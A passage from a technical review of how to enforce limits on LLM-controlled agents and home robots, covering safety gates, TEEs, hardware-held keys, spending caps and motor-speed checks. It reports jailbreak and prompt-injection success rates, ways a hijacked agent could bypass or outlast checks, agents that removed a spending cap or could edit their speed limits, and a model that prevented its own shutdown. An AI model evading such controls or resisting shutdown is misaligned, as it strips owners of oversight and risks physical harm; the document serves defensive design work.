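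In simulation, RoboGuard cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 92.3% to 2.3%. The rate was 5.2% when the attack could use the gate's internal state. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the formulas, but acknowledge that safety then depends on whether the formulas match what the designer meant. The failures came from missing or wrong formulas. Some tests required the model to classify a hammer as a possible weapon.

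SafeGate, from Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, gives more of the decision to fixed rules:

1. A language model lists the hazards it finds in the command, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. It also notes any missing information.
2. SafeGate matches each hazard to a template that people have written, based on a safety standard for personal care robots.
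3. Fixed rules reject the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented. They refer it to a person if a hazard has no template or critical information is missing. Otherwise they authorise it.
4. The templates for an authorised command become a contract, a set of conditions that SafeGate checks against the plan and again during execution. A breach halts the robot, and the planner cannot override the halt.

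Obi and colleagues tested the gate on 230 commands. It authorised none of the 100 unsafe ones and 77 of the 83 safe ones. GPT-4o, used alone as a judge, also blocked every unsafe command but authorised only 43 of the safe ones. RoboGuard authorised 39 of the unsafe commands. In 30 hazardous simulated scenes, SafeGate blocked every task and RoboGuard authorised 28. Obi and colleagues report only qualitative results for the physical robot.

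SafeGate did worse on ambiguous commands, such as one to bring someone a bottle with unknown contents. These commands should be referred to a person, but SafeGate referred only 28% of them, compared with 91% for GPT-4o. The fixed rules also depend on the model's list of hazards, and if the model misses one, they authorise the command by default. Running the gate in a TEE would protect the rules and templates from tampering, but it would not make the model's list of hazards more complete.

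Results from a gate's own developers may not carry over to other tests. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six gates, not including SafeGate, in simulated homes, using 300 unsafe instructions, five jailbreaking methods and 300 safe tasks. When GPT-4o planned the robot's actions without a gate, 48% of the unsafe instructions led to the intended harm. RoboGuard reduced this to 24%. In its developers' tests the figure was 2.3%, but those tests used different tasks and a different planner.

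A gate called RoboSafe cut the harm rate to 6%, but it blocked 91% of the safe tasks and its checks took about 23 seconds per task. AgentSpec, which uses only fixed rules, took almost no time and blocked 3% of the safe tasks, but 36% of the unsafe instructions still ended in harm. A version of Llama Guard, a small trained classifier, ranked best overall, with 3% of safe tasks blocked and a harm rate of 20%.

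Newer models may be better judges. Sun and Zhang's discouraging results come from models that were carrying out a task, and a separate model whose only job is to look for danger might do better. For now, a designer can use a gate to make harmful acts rarer but shouldn't count it as a limit. On the home robot, the gate would check commands before the speed and purchase limits, which would still apply to any harmful command it missed.

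## Choosing where the check sits

A TEE can restrict an agent if the reference monitor runs inside the TEE and the agent runs outside it. Putting the agent inside only protects the agent from the rest of the device. The home robot could still order a $400 coffee machine, and the TEE would ensure only that no other software tampered with the order. The two designs are easy to confuse because they use the same processors and the same attestation reports.

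### AgenTEE and the protected agent

Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTEE*, split an agent into parts and run each part in its own confidential virtual machine, using Arm CCA. One machine holds the agent's program, which builds prompts and chooses tools. Another holds the language model. Outside applications that the agent calls, such as a banking or travel service, have machines of their own. The parts come together as follows:

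1. The device loads a publicly available software image into each protected machine.
2. Each machine opens an encrypted connection to the company that owns its part and sends an attestation report.
3. If the report shows the expected software, the company sends its secrets, such as model weights, prompts or program code.
4. The machines exchange messages through shared memory that the operating system and hypervisor can't read. The app on the user's screen runs in the normal world and only passes requests along.

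The design is for companies that trust neither one another nor the software on the user's device. It keeps their models and code secret and stops malware on a phone from quietly rewriting the agent's instructions.

No chips with CCA were on sale when Abdollahi and colleagues ran their tests, so they used an inexpensive development board with an open-source prototype of CCA. They ran a chatbot and a travel planner, each with two small language models. Answers took less than 5.15% longer than they did with ordinary processes on the same board. The board was slow, and a single answer took between 98 seconds and eight minutes. Abdollahi and colleagues expect phones to be much faster, but warn that performance on real CCA hardware may differ from the prototype's.

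None of this restricts the agent, which still has access to all its passwords and can still act on a malicious email. In their survey of such systems, Forough and colleagues likewise describe the security goals as narrower than full agent safety.

Protecting an agent's memory can also make the agent harder to inspect. The barrier that keeps out malware also keeps out the owner's security software. Someone investigating a strange purchase could see the request and the resulting order, but not the prompts and reasoning in between, unless the agent's maker had provided a log.

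Separate machines could still be used to limit the agent. For example, a banking application in its own machine could refuse large payments, and the agent would be unable to alter the application. Abdollahi and colleagues did not test such a check.

### Proof-of-Guardrail and the evidence that a check ran

Someone who uses another person's agent online can't see whether its developer runs the safety filter they advertise. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check by putting the agent and its guardrail, a program that screens the model's inputs and outputs, in the same TEE. KNOX, by Duddu and colleagues, also keeps the agent and monitor together, inside Intel TDX.

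1. A wrapper program containing an open-source guardrail starts in the TEE, and the hardware records a hash of it.
2. The developer's private agent loads afterwards, so the hash doesn't cover it. The wrapper passes the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs through the guardrail.
3. The hardware signs a report containing the wrapper's hash and a hash of the response. The report can also cover the user's input.
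4. The user checks the signature and compares the hashes with the public code and the message they received.

A valid report proves that this exact guardrail ran when the agent produced this response, and that nobody has changed the response since. Jin and colleagues simulated tampering with the guardrail, the report and the response, and verification detected all 210 attempts.

The report doesn't prove that the response is safe. In tests, a guardrail called Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of its alarms were false. A dishonest developer can also study the guardrail's public code and build an agent that gets past it.

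Keeping the agent and guardrail in one TEE is also risky because an agent that can run commands there might bypass the guardrail. The report would presumably still look valid, since it doesn't cover the agent. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only prompts, not executable code, but that would rule out many agents that write and run programs.

In tests on an Amazon cloud server, the guardrail and the agent's responses took 25% to 38% longer than without a TEE. Each report took another 0.1 seconds to produce and 5 milliseconds to verify. The server cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent, an 18.5-fold increase, mainly because the guardrail and everything it depends on had to fit in protected memory. On a phone or robot, the memory itself would probably be the constraint.

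### Five places for the check

A monitor kept separate from the agent can sit in at least five places, and the nearest to the agent is the operating system. In *ContractWarden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor into the Linux kernel. A person marks each listed file as open to the agent, closed to it, or readable but not to be sent. When a program reads a file of the third kind, the kernel cuts off that program's network access, along with that of any other program that receives the data. The monitor passed all 570 runs of 19 security tests. But Cui and colleagues assume that the agent has no administrator rights, and they say the monitor fails if the kernel is compromised.

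A hypervisor isolates the monitor from the agent more strongly. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent in a small virtual machine and the monitor outside it. The monitor receives the agent's actions as file operations or network requests, whether the agent calls a tool or runs a script it has just written. The agent would have to break out of the virtual machine to attack the monitor, and the paper's threat model excludes such escapes.

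KAIROS can also postpone a decision. If its written policy doesn't settle whether a change to a file is acceptable, the monitor holds the change and lets the agent continue on a copy. A language model or a person decides later, after seeing what the change led to. On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, this cut the success rate of attacks from 47.0% to 2.7% without reducing the agent's useful work. When the monitor instead refused everything the policy didn't cover, it stopped about as many attacks, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its ordinary tasks. The method suits files and some messages, but not a robot's movements, because the robot can't try them out on a copy of its surroundings.

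A TEE or a separate chip protects the check from alteration even by an agent that controls the main operating system.

A check on a remote server is furthest from the agent, which can't edit a program running on, for example, a bank's computer. However, the server receives only messages, and it may have no way to tell whether a person or the agent sent them. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) proves that no approval procedure can solve this if everything the person sends passes through a computer the agent controls. The person needs a trusted device outside the agent's control, and that device has to prove to the server that it holds its own key. The paper's prototype uses a phone or a hardware wallet, a small device that stores signing keys, and requires a button press or a biometric check.

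Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the agent can't physically operate the device. A home robot might be able to press a button, so a fingerprint is the better choice there.

| Place | What the agent can reach | Delay | If the network fails | Code to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The check itself, if the agent takes over the kernel | 12% to 62% on file-heavy work in tests by Cui and colleagues | The check still works | The whole kernel |
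| Hypervisor | The channels out of its virtual machine | About 2 ms per file operation and 1 ms per network request in KAIROS | The check still works | The monitor, the host system and the hypervisor, which has about 300,000 lines in the Arm setup that Abdollahi and colleagues describe |
| TEE | Requests to the check, and often whether it runs | Under 5.15% for a whole agent in AgenTEE, and probably less for a small check | The check still works | The check and the firmware that isolates it, including about 27,000 lines in CCA's management layer |
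| Separate chip | The commands that the chip accepts | About 341 ms per signature on one chip | The check still works | The chip's own firmware |
| Remote server | Messages to the server, and any account the server trusts | A network round trip, plus the wait if a person must approve | Actions that need the server stop | The server's software, and the trusted device if a person approves |

The delays come from different tasks and machines, so they give only a rough sense of scale. The figure for the separate chip comes from tests of a trusted platform module in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026). A third of a second hardly matters for a purchase, but it would be far too long for motor commands, since an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 17 cm in that time.

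The places that are hardest for the agent to reach also tend to give a check the least information. A kernel monitor can track a confidential file from one program to another, while a chip receives only the message it has to sign. A designer can therefore put checks in several places, such as a hypervisor that monitors files on the dedicated computer and a chip that protects the release key.

### Microsoft's guidance for devices that customers own

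Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (September 2026) also recommends separating the agent from the check. Edge AI here means AI that runs on or near the device where people use it. Microsoft tells designers to assume that prompt injection will happen and writes that model output "should recommend actions, not authorize them".

A mediator outside the model decides by fixed rules what the agent can do. It permits only listed actions, restricts their details, limits how often the agent can take them, and releases passwords or keys only for approved actions. Microsoft says the hardware should protect this mediator and attest to it. Microsoft also says confidential computing doesn't constrain a manipulated model that acts through channels it is allowed to use.

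Microsoft advises keeping verification and enforcement local on a device that loses its connection, because updates and cancellations from the cloud won't arrive. The device should postpone any risky operation that its hardware can't protect. A robot, for example, could keep tidying up offline but leave its shopping until later.

Microsoft acknowledges that a permitted action can still be unsafe. For serious or irreversible actions, it recommends an additional safeguard, such as independent approval or an interlock. Its guidance is general and includes no test results.

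### Limits that work by withholding a key

A chip can withhold the key an action needs even if it can't stop an agent from attempting the action. This works for payments, software releases, encrypted files and electronic locks, but not for a motor that turns whenever current reaches it.

For the dedicated computer, whose owner wants to approve every software release, moving the signing key into a chip isn't enough. The agent can't copy the key, but it can still use it through the chip, which has no way to distinguish a signature the owner wanted from one that an email tricked the agent into requesting. Sambrook and Sovio studied this kind of agent, which signs documents and code. With an emulated chip holding the key and the other checks switched off, prompt injections still obtained a signature on the wrong document in 22% of 72 attempts.

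To prevent this, the owner can approve a particular file before the agent reads any outside content. Software records the file's hash and refuses to sign anything else. With this and the other protections on, none of 144 attacks succeeded. If the agent still has to write the file, nobody can record a hash in advance, so a person has to approve the signature later.

Sambrook and Sovio also tried using a language model to judge whether each request matched the owner's wishes. When the substitute document had a plausible name, the model blocked none of 60 attempts. They conclude that the guarantee has to come from the recorded hash or a person.

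Their hash comparison and their quota of 15 signatures per session both run in ordinary software on the main computer. Their design relies on the operating system's kernel being sound. An agent that controlled the kernel might skip both checks and call the chip directly. To make the limit hold against such an agent, a designer has to move the checks into a trusted execution environment (TEE) or the chip itself.

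Keys that never leave the chip are also safer than passwords that a mediator hands over. Once the agent has a password, it can copy and reuse it, whereas a signature covers only the message the chip signed. Microsoft reduces the risk with passwords by tying them to approved software and a narrow set of actions, and by putting a time limit on their release.

### The $50 purchase limit in a secure element

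Until now, the home robot's purchase check has run in the secure world of its main processor. Suppose the designer moves the comparison into the secure element, next to the payment key. *Policy-coupled signing* is the term that *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) uses for hardware that checks a transaction against limits and refuses to sign if it breaks them. A purchase of detergent would go like this:

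1. The agent chooses an $18 bottle and prepares a payment message with the shop's name, the amount and an order number.
2. The secure element reads the amount from the message and compares it with $50.
3. Because $18 is within the limit, the chip signs the message. It would refuse a message for $51.
4. The bank checks the signature and pays exactly the amount in the signed message.

The chip must receive the full message. If the main computer sends only a hash, as it can with many signing systems, the chip has no amount to check. The bank must also refuse payments from the robot that lack the chip's signature, because otherwise an agent that finds a card number saved in a browser could pay without using the chip.

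| What happens | Result | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders a $400 coffee machine in one payment | The chip refuses | Nothing more needed |
| The agent rewrites the robot's shopping software | The limit still holds | Nothing more needed |
| The agent spends $400 in eight payments of $50 | The chip signs all eight | A running total |
| The agent pays the same bill twice | The chip signs both payments | A running total, and a bank that rejects repeated order numbers |
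| A shop charges $45 for a $20 item | The chip signs | A judgement about the price |
| The agent pays a fraudulent shop $49 | The chip signs | A list of approved shops |

A limit on each purchase is weak protection against a fast agent. At 341 ms per signature, a chip could sign about 175 payments of $49 in a minute, totaling more than $8,500. A bank might notice, but each payment would be within the chip's limit.

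An ordinary attack can cause repeated payments. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose plan contains one payment. After a prompt injection, the agent pays the attacker and then the real bill. A monitor that checks each payment separately can allow both.

Current models also make such mistakes when dealing with dishonest sellers. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, and nine models fell for a seller's trap at least once. Repeat charges and quotes above the list price accounted for 79% of these cases, and a cap on each purchase would miss both if each payment was under the cap. Three models made no payment or budget errors and passed 79 of the 80 tasks, so using a good model helps, but it doesn't enforce a limit.

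Commercial products can have the same gap. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, announced wallets for agents in August 2026. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026), the spending controls covered single payments and left sequences of payments to the application using the wallet. On a home robot, the agent might be able to edit that application.

The designer can close much of the gap by storing a running total in the secure element. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, combines a limit per transaction with an overall budget and a list of approved recipients. Raising a spending limit requires the owner's biometric confirmation.

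A weekly budget also requires the chip to detect when the week ends. If it takes the date from the main operating system, an agent in control of that system can start a new week at any time. The bank could supply a signed date instead. A simpler option is an allowance that needs no clock. The owner approves a $150 allowance with a fingerprint, and the chip subtracts each payment as it signs and stops signing once the allowance runs out. A hijacked agent could then spend at most $150 before the owner had to approve more. However, an order the shop later cancels still uses up part of the allowance.

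The fingerprint has to reach the chip by a route the agent can't imitate. In tests by Breckenridge and colleagues, some agents that could read their owner's email removed a spending cap that was supposed to need human approval. Apple avoids the operating system for some confirmations on its phones by physically connecting a button to the Secure Enclave.

The owner could also approve every purchase. SC Media's *Ledger launches open-source toolkit for secure AI agents* (2026) describes a cryptocurrency product that works this way. The agent can read balances and draft transactions, but a person has to confirm each transfer on a separate signing device. This stops a run of small payments if the person reads each request. Someone who has to approve every bottle of detergent may soon stop reading, so at home it is probably better to give the agent an allowance for small purchases and require a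 fingerprint for large ones.

The chip cannot detect a bad deal in either arrangement. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends putting firm limits, such as spending caps and approved recipients, as close to the wallet as possible. It recommends using other controls, including referral to a person, for questions such as whether a seller is suitable. On the home robot, a language model could compare prices before the agent orders, and the allowance would cap the loss when the model was wrong.

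## Checking motor commands inside a trusted execution environment

So far, a separate motion controller has enforced the home robot's 0.5 m/s limit. The designer could save money by leaving that controller out and putting the speed check in the secure world of the main processor. The check would then have to run on time, several times a second, on a processor it shares with an operating system the agent may control.

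### One command from the plan to the motor

The robot is carrying a cup to the table, and someone is standing nearby. A command that would move the arm at 0.8 m/s takes this route:

1. The agent's planning software picks a movement. A control program in the normal world turns it into motor commands and recalculates them at a fixed interval, the control period, to correct the movement as it goes.
2. The control program passes a command to the operating system. A small piece of software there, the dispatcher, makes a secure monitor call instead of writing to the motor.
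3. The Secure Monitor switches the processor to the secure world.
4. The checking program reads the sensor that detects people and looks up the rule for that situation. With someone nearby, the highest permitted speed is 0.5 m/s.
5. The checker drops the command or replaces it with a slower one. If the command had been within the limit, the checker would have written it to the motor's electronics over a bus, the wires that carry messages between the processor and other parts.
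6. The processor returns to the normal world, and the control program calculates its next command.

The bus in step 5 must belong to the secure world. If the normal world can also write to it, an agent that controls the operating system can send a 0.8 m/s command straight to the motor. The command would bypass the checker even though the checker is intact, so the design would fail Anderson's requirement that the check always apply.

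TrustZone can block the normal world's requests to the bus, but components other than the processor send requests too. Arm points out that most modern chips contain graphics processors and controllers that copy data between memory and devices, and that some of these don't label their requests correctly as secure or non-secure. The designer also has to restrict what each of them can reach.

Moving the bus into the trusted execution environment also moves any other device on the same wires, such as a battery gauge, and adds the bus's driver software to the code that people have to verify. However, Habeeb and Chen, who built the Ringmaster system for drones, found that drivers for simple buses are often small and that well-tested open-source versions exist.

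### Contego-TEE, an early design

*Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks* (Hasan, 2019) presented a checker of this kind called Contego-TEE. It ran on a small wheeled rover controlled by a Raspberry Pi 3, an inexpensive hobbyist computer. Its rules specified which programs could use each motor, which commands fitted the current sensor readings, and how many commands a program could send in one control period.

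When a command broke a rule, the checker either ignored it or sent a safe command of its own. A motor that receives no new command keeps following the last one, so the checker can keep a slow arm from speeding up by ignoring the request. But if the arm is already moving at 0.8 m/s when a child walks in, the checker has to send a safe command.

In one test, the rover followed a line on the floor while malicious code switched off one of its motors. The rover stopped making progress without Contego-TEE but kept going with it. The check added about 20 ms to the control program's running time on average, and at most 43 ms. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels about 2 cm in 43 ms.

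The prototype didn't secure the bus. Its dispatcher was part of the Linux kernel, so an agent in control of the kernel could have bypassed it. The board couldn't have prevented this. *Raspberry Pi 3*, a page from OP-TEE, the open-source project that supplied the secure-world software, warns that the board lacks the hardware to protect memory and peripherals and that the software "IS NOT SECURE" on it. The tests are useful evidence about rules and delays, but they don't show that the check would still work if the operating system were hostile.

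### SCATE and the cost of checking everything

*You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (Hasan and Mohan, 2023) uses the same type of board to study what happens when there isn't time to check every command. Its system, SCATE, pairs each state of the machine with the actions permitted in that state. For instance, if the rover is to the left of its line, the permitted action is to move right. Other rules set ranges, such as a maximum of 45 degrees for each joint of a robot arm.

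The rover's control program runs every 200 ms and issues four commands, two for wheel speed and two for direction. With all four checked, each run took 261 ms, so it would not have finished before the next was due. Hasan and Mohan warn that such delays may cause a rover to stall, steer badly or crash.

Switching between worlds took about 66 ms per check and accounted for nearly all of the extra time. On a simulated microcontroller with much simpler software, a switch took 2 ms. Hasan and Mohan attribute the difference to the chain of software calls that Linux and OP-TEE add. Contego-TEE probably had a smaller delay on the same type of board because it called the secure world directly from the kernel.

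SCATE therefore checks a random subset of the commands and changes the subset every cycle, so that an attacker can't target the unchecked ones. On the rover, it checks two of the four commands.

Suppose one of the four commands is bad and every pair is equally likely to be chosen. Three of the six possible pairs include the bad command, so the chance of catching it is 50%. If the attacker sends the same bad command in every cycle, the chance of catching it at least once in *n* cycles is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ.

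| Cycles | Time on the rover | Chance of at least one catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 s | 50% |
| 2 | 0.4 s | 75% |
| 3 | 0.6 s | 87.5% |
| 5 | 1.0 s | 96.9% |
| 7 | 1.4 s | 99.2% |

On average, one bad command reaches the motor before SCATE catches one. SCATE blocks only the command it catches, so unless the machine also stops or raises an alarm, the next bad command has an even chance of getting through. If two of the four commands are bad, SCATE has a five in six chance of catching at least one and a one in six chance of blocking both.

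SCATE checks some commands more often than others. The designer gives each command a weight, and SCATE models the choice as a game in which the designer picks commands to check and an attacker picks commands to falsify. It then calculates the checking probabilities that cover the most weight against the attacker's best choice. In one example with three commands and time for two checks, SCATE checks two of the commands in 75% of cycles each and the third in 50%.

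### Results on four machines

Hasan and Mohan tested SCATE on a rover, a drone's flight controller, a robot arm and a medical syringe pump, with 1,000 trials on each. They gave all commands equal weight and checked at most half of them.

| Machine | Time limit | Commands checked | Injected fault | Average time to detect | Time within which SCATE detected 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 200 ms | 2 of 4 | Excessive speed on one wheel | 1 cycle (0.2 s) | 3 cycles (0.6 s) |
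| Flight controller | 200 ms | 2 of 5 | Wrong signal to one propeller | 2 cycles (0.4 s) | 8 cycles (1.6 s) |
| Robot arm | 250 ms | 2 of 4 | Wrong angle, so the arm can't return to its start | 3 cycles (0.75 s) | 12 cycles (3 s) |
| Syringe pump | 300 ms | 3 of 7 | More fluid than permitted | 2 cycles (0.6 s) | 8 cycles (2.4 s) |

All four machines met their time limits with SCATE but missed them when every command was checked. SCATE used 30% to 47% less processor time than full checking, though still 1.5 to 3.2 times as much as running with no checks.

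The rover and the arm each had two of four commands checked, so choosing every pair with equal probability would have given them the same delays. The arm's figures fit a faulty command that SCATE checked in only about one cycle in three. Apparently the calculated probabilities can be quite uneven even when the weights are equal, so a designer should work out how often each command is actually checked.

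These delays reflect how soon SCATE checked the faulty command. They are weak evidence of how well it recognises one, because the checker was already set up to detect the injected faults. Hasan and Mohan assume a perfect checker and suggest adjusting the calculation if the real one makes mistakes.

### When one missed command is enough

Hasan and Mohan argue that a machine's inertia makes a short delay in detecting false commands tolerable. In their simulation, false commands turned off a drone's propellers at three points in a flight. SCATE detected each attack within eight cycles, and the drone lost some height but didn't crash. But at the flight controller's real cycle of 200 ms, eight cycles last 1.6 seconds. A drone with no thrust falls about 12 m in that time, so one flying lower would hit the ground.

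Inertia gives even less protection when a single command does the damage. One command can make a robot arm open its gripper and drop a pan of boiling water, and blocking the next command won't undo the spill. If the speed-limit check misses one command at 1 m/s, the arm moves 20 cm before the next 200 ms cycle begins.

SCATE has a more basic weakness as a limit on an agent. The normal world sends commands that SCATE doesn't select for checking straight to the motor, and Hasan and Mohan acknowledge that an attacker can still falsify these commands. The random choice also seems to run in the normal world. If so, an agent that controls the operating system could stop selecting commands for checking, whatever probabilities the designer chose.

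Hasan and Mohan suggest two changes for future work. One is to send every command through the secure world but check only some of them. The other is to collect several commands and switch worlds once for the whole group. Grouping looks better for the home robot. Comparing four numbers takes very little time, so one switch of about 66 ms could cover all four of the rover's commands and leave more than half of the 200 ms for everything else. With the 2 ms switch, four separate checks would also fit easily.

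Random checking may therefore be necessary mainly when switching is slow. In Hasan and Mohan's simulated workloads, where each check added 10% to a task's running time, the system could check every command as long as the processor was no more than 60% busy, or 40% if each task issued eight to ten commands. Enforcing a speed limit without exception requires a processor with that much spare time.

### Keeping the check running

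A secure bus stops the agent from bypassing the checker, but TrustZone's timing weakness may still let the agent slow the checker down or prevent it from running.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Demo*, showed that an attacker who controlled the main operating system of a simulated drone could push it off course by slowing the processor, without altering any code in the secure world. When the attacker halved the processor's speed, the software that worked out the drone's position could no longer keep up. The drone strayed more than 3 m from its path, far enough to hit machinery in the factory where it was flying.

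Their system, RT-TEE, first published in 2022, prevents this with three hardware features:

- **Control over devices.** Every request to a device has to pass through the secure world, which can refuse it.
- **A secure timer.** It interrupts the main operating system at set times and hands the processor to the secure world.
- **A clock that nobody can change.** Otherwise an attacker could make a late check look punctual.

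When the attacker tried to slow the processor during the protected run, RT-TEE refused the request because critical tasks were running, and the drone stayed close to its path. RT-TEE also limits how long an untrusted program can occupy a bus, because a command checked on time can still arrive too late if it has to wait for the bus.

### How Ringmaster keeps a drone flying

A program in the secure world often needs something from the main operating system, such as a network connection. If the program waits for an answer, a hostile operating system can block it by never replying. Putting the network software into the secure world would avoid the wait but add a lot of code that must be verified.

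Ringmaster, published in January 2026, lets the protected program make a request without waiting for the answer. The program puts the request in a queue in shared memory, continues working and checks for an answer later. A secure timer regularly interrupts Linux. Ringmaster's scheduler guarantees each protected program a share of processor time and treats Linux as another program with its own share.

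Habeeb and Chen tested this on a four-propeller drone. A separate autopilot kept the drone stable, while a Raspberry Pi 4B planned its route and sent instructions to the autopilot over a serial link. Without protection, any program on the Raspberry Pi could crash the drone by sending commands over that link. Ringmaster assigned the link and the LiDAR, a laser distance sensor, to the secure side.

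In one experiment, an obstacle came into view of the drone's LiDAR during flight. When the planner ran as an ordinary Linux program and the researchers stopped it, the drone failed to avoid the obstacle. With Ringmaster, the planner kept the drone away from it even after the researchers had used up the system's resources or crashed Linux.

The protection cost little in throughput, the amount of data moved per second:

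| Task | Ordinary Linux program | With Ringmaster |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | 947 MiB/s | 937 MiB/s |
| Writing a file | 826 MiB/s | 804 MiB/s |
| Receiving data over the network | 111 MiB/s | 111 MiB/s |

The overhead was between 0% and 3%, and files reached the protected program at nearly 1 GiB per second. Individual requests to Linux took between 1.2 and 3.5 times as long on average, but they still averaged less than a tenth of a millisecond, and the critical commands to the autopilot don't depend on Linux. Habeeb and Chen gave the protected program its own processor core for these measurements, so delays might be longer on a busier machine.

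Ringmaster's secure operating system has about 28,000 lines of code, which is far easier to examine than Linux but still a lot to verify completely. Habeeb and Chen tested their code but didn't prove it correct. The Raspberry Pi 4B lacks the memory protection that TrustZone normally relies on, so they isolated the secure side's memory with the processor's virtualisation features.

On the home robot, the same approach would let the speed check run at fixed times whether or not the agent had sent a command. The checker could read the arm's speed, detect that someone had come close and slow the motors itself. The designer would also have to decide what the arm does when commands stop arriving. Stopping gently is a sensible default for an arm, but not for a drone, which has to keep flying.

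### Sensors that the check does not control

A speed limit that applies only near people is only as reliable as the sensor that detects them, so the sensor's readings shouldn't pass through an operating system that the agent may control.

The designer can ensure this by assigning the sensor to the secure world, as Habeeb and Chen did with the LiDAR. This is harder with a camera, because recognising a person in an image takes a large vision model, which would normally run under Linux, perhaps on a graphics processor. Moving all of it into the secure world would make the check too big to verify. A simple distance sensor needs much less code, so it suits the home robot's checker better, even though it can't tell a person from a chair.

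Some information may still have to come from the normal world. Encryption and authentication can reveal tampering with data that only travels through Linux, such as instructions from a ground station, but they don't help when the data originates in a device or program that Linux controls. Habeeb and Chen say that safety-critical software shouldn't trust such data blindly, and point to research on hiding watermarks in LiDAR data to make changes detectable.

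The checker can also use untrusted information, but only to make the arm more cautious. If the vision model running under Linux reports a person, the arm slows down, but if it reports nobody, the checker ignores the report and relies on its own sensor. A hostile agent could then slow the robot unnecessarily but couldn't make it move dangerously fast.

A sensor that belongs to the secure world can still be wrong, for example if something is covering it. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, describes combining several measurements of the same quantity to limit the influence of compromised sensors. This works only if enough of the sensors are trustworthy. With three distance sensors covering the same area, for instance, the checker can use the middle reading, which stays within the range of the two working sensors if the third is faulty. But if two of the three report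 through Linux, an agent that controls Linux can choose the middle reading, so adding untrusted sensors can make this method weaker than using a single secure sensor.

### What TEEs do in deployed machines

Researchers have proposed many ways to keep time-critical programs running in TEEs, but Habeeb and Chen had difficulty finding real machines that use these methods. From what they observed, deployed drones, robots and similar machines mostly use TEEs for secure boot and cryptography.

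Trusted execution environments that offer convenient access to files and networks usually leave scheduling to the untrusted operating system, so they can't guarantee that a check on a motor command runs on time. Those that do guarantee it tend to offer programmers very little, and even small changes take a lot of work. Ringmaster tries to remove that trade-off, but it is a research prototype and requires changes to the Linux kernel.

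Using the secure world to limit a robot's movements therefore has little track record outside the laboratory. *From bits to atoms* recommends that safety-related stops keep working even when the main controller is compromised. This is easier to arrange when the safety controller is separate from the main processor. On the home robot, the designer would do better to keep the speed limit in the motion controller and use the secure world for rules that need more information, such as which rooms the robot may enter.

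## Motion limits and emergency stops outside the agent's computer

The motion controller that enforces the home robot's 0.5 m/s limit is a kind of safety controller, a device that factories have used for decades to stop machines from injuring people. Engineers have standard methods for wiring one, estimating how often it will fail, and calculating how early it must act. They developed these methods mainly to handle broken parts and human error, so the methods only partly apply to an agent that works against the limit.

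### The safety controller

A safety controller is a small computer, or in a simple machine a set of relays, that decides whether the motors may run. It doesn't decide where they go. On the home robot, it would work like this:

1. The agent's computer sends movement commands to the drives, the electronics that feed current to the motors.
2. The safety controller reads its own distance sensor, a speed sensor on each joint, the bumper and the emergency stop button. None of these signals passes through the agent's computer.
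3. Many times a second, the controller compares each reading with a fixed limit.
4. While every reading is within its limit, the controller sends the drives a permission signal. They can power the motors only while they receive it.
5. If a reading crosses its limit, the signal stops and so does the arm. The same happens if the controller loses power or a wire breaks.

Because of step 5, an agent can't keep the arm moving by cutting the controller's power. People can also predict what the controller will do without understanding the agent. An arm moving at 0.8 m/s near a person triggers a stop whether the agent misjudged the scene, followed a malicious note on the fridge or meant to hit someone. The controller also doesn't respond to harm that the agent does within the permitted speed.

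Palisade Research found that a language model running a robot dog sometimes prevented its own shutdown when the stop button worked through software that the model could change. *GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes that data centres add physical measures, such as electromechanical disconnection of network cables, to the software that isolates a dangerous model.

A separate controller still has settings, and the agent must not be able to change them. Commercial robots have had security flaws, and the agent that Sun and Zhang tested could edit the file containing its arm's speed limits. The home robot's designer could store the limits in the safety controller and have it accept changes only through a connector inside the closed housing.

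### Dual-channel wiring

The contacts inside a stop button can weld together, so pressing the button does nothing. Dual-channel wiring guards against this by giving the button two sets of contacts, each with its own wires to the controller. Both circuits are normally closed, and opening either one stops the machine.

The controller also compares the two channels. If only one opens, the controller stops the machine and prevents a restart until someone has repaired the fault. Many controllers also send short test pulses down the wires to detect whether any two are touching. Inside the controller, two processors often run the same check, and the permission signal stops if their results differ.

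The second channel helps when faults are independent. If both channels use a type of sensor that can't detect glass doors, both will miss them. Two processors running the same faulty program will also produce the same wrong answer.

### Safe torque off and the three stop categories

A typical robot motor turns because transistors in its drive switch the current through its windings in a rapid pattern. A function called safe torque off blocks the signals that operate those transistors, using a circuit that the drive's ordinary software can't override. Without the pattern, the motor can't produce torque, whatever the agent's computer commands. The rest of the drive can stay on and keep reporting the arm's position.

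Safe torque off doesn't apply a brake, so a moving arm coasts and a raised one sinks unless a mechanical brake holds it. Robot arms often have brakes that a spring closes and an electric current holds open, so they clamp when the current stops. Dangerous voltages can also remain in the drive, so a technician has to disconnect the supply before repairing the drive.

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for electrical equipment on machines, defines three stop categories:

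| Stop category | What happens to motor power | Effect on the home robot's arm | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off immediately | The arm coasts until friction or its brakes stop it | The stop can be abrupt or uncontrolled |
| 1 | The motors brake the machine, then the power goes off | The arm slows smoothly and then loses power | The smooth part depends on a working drive |
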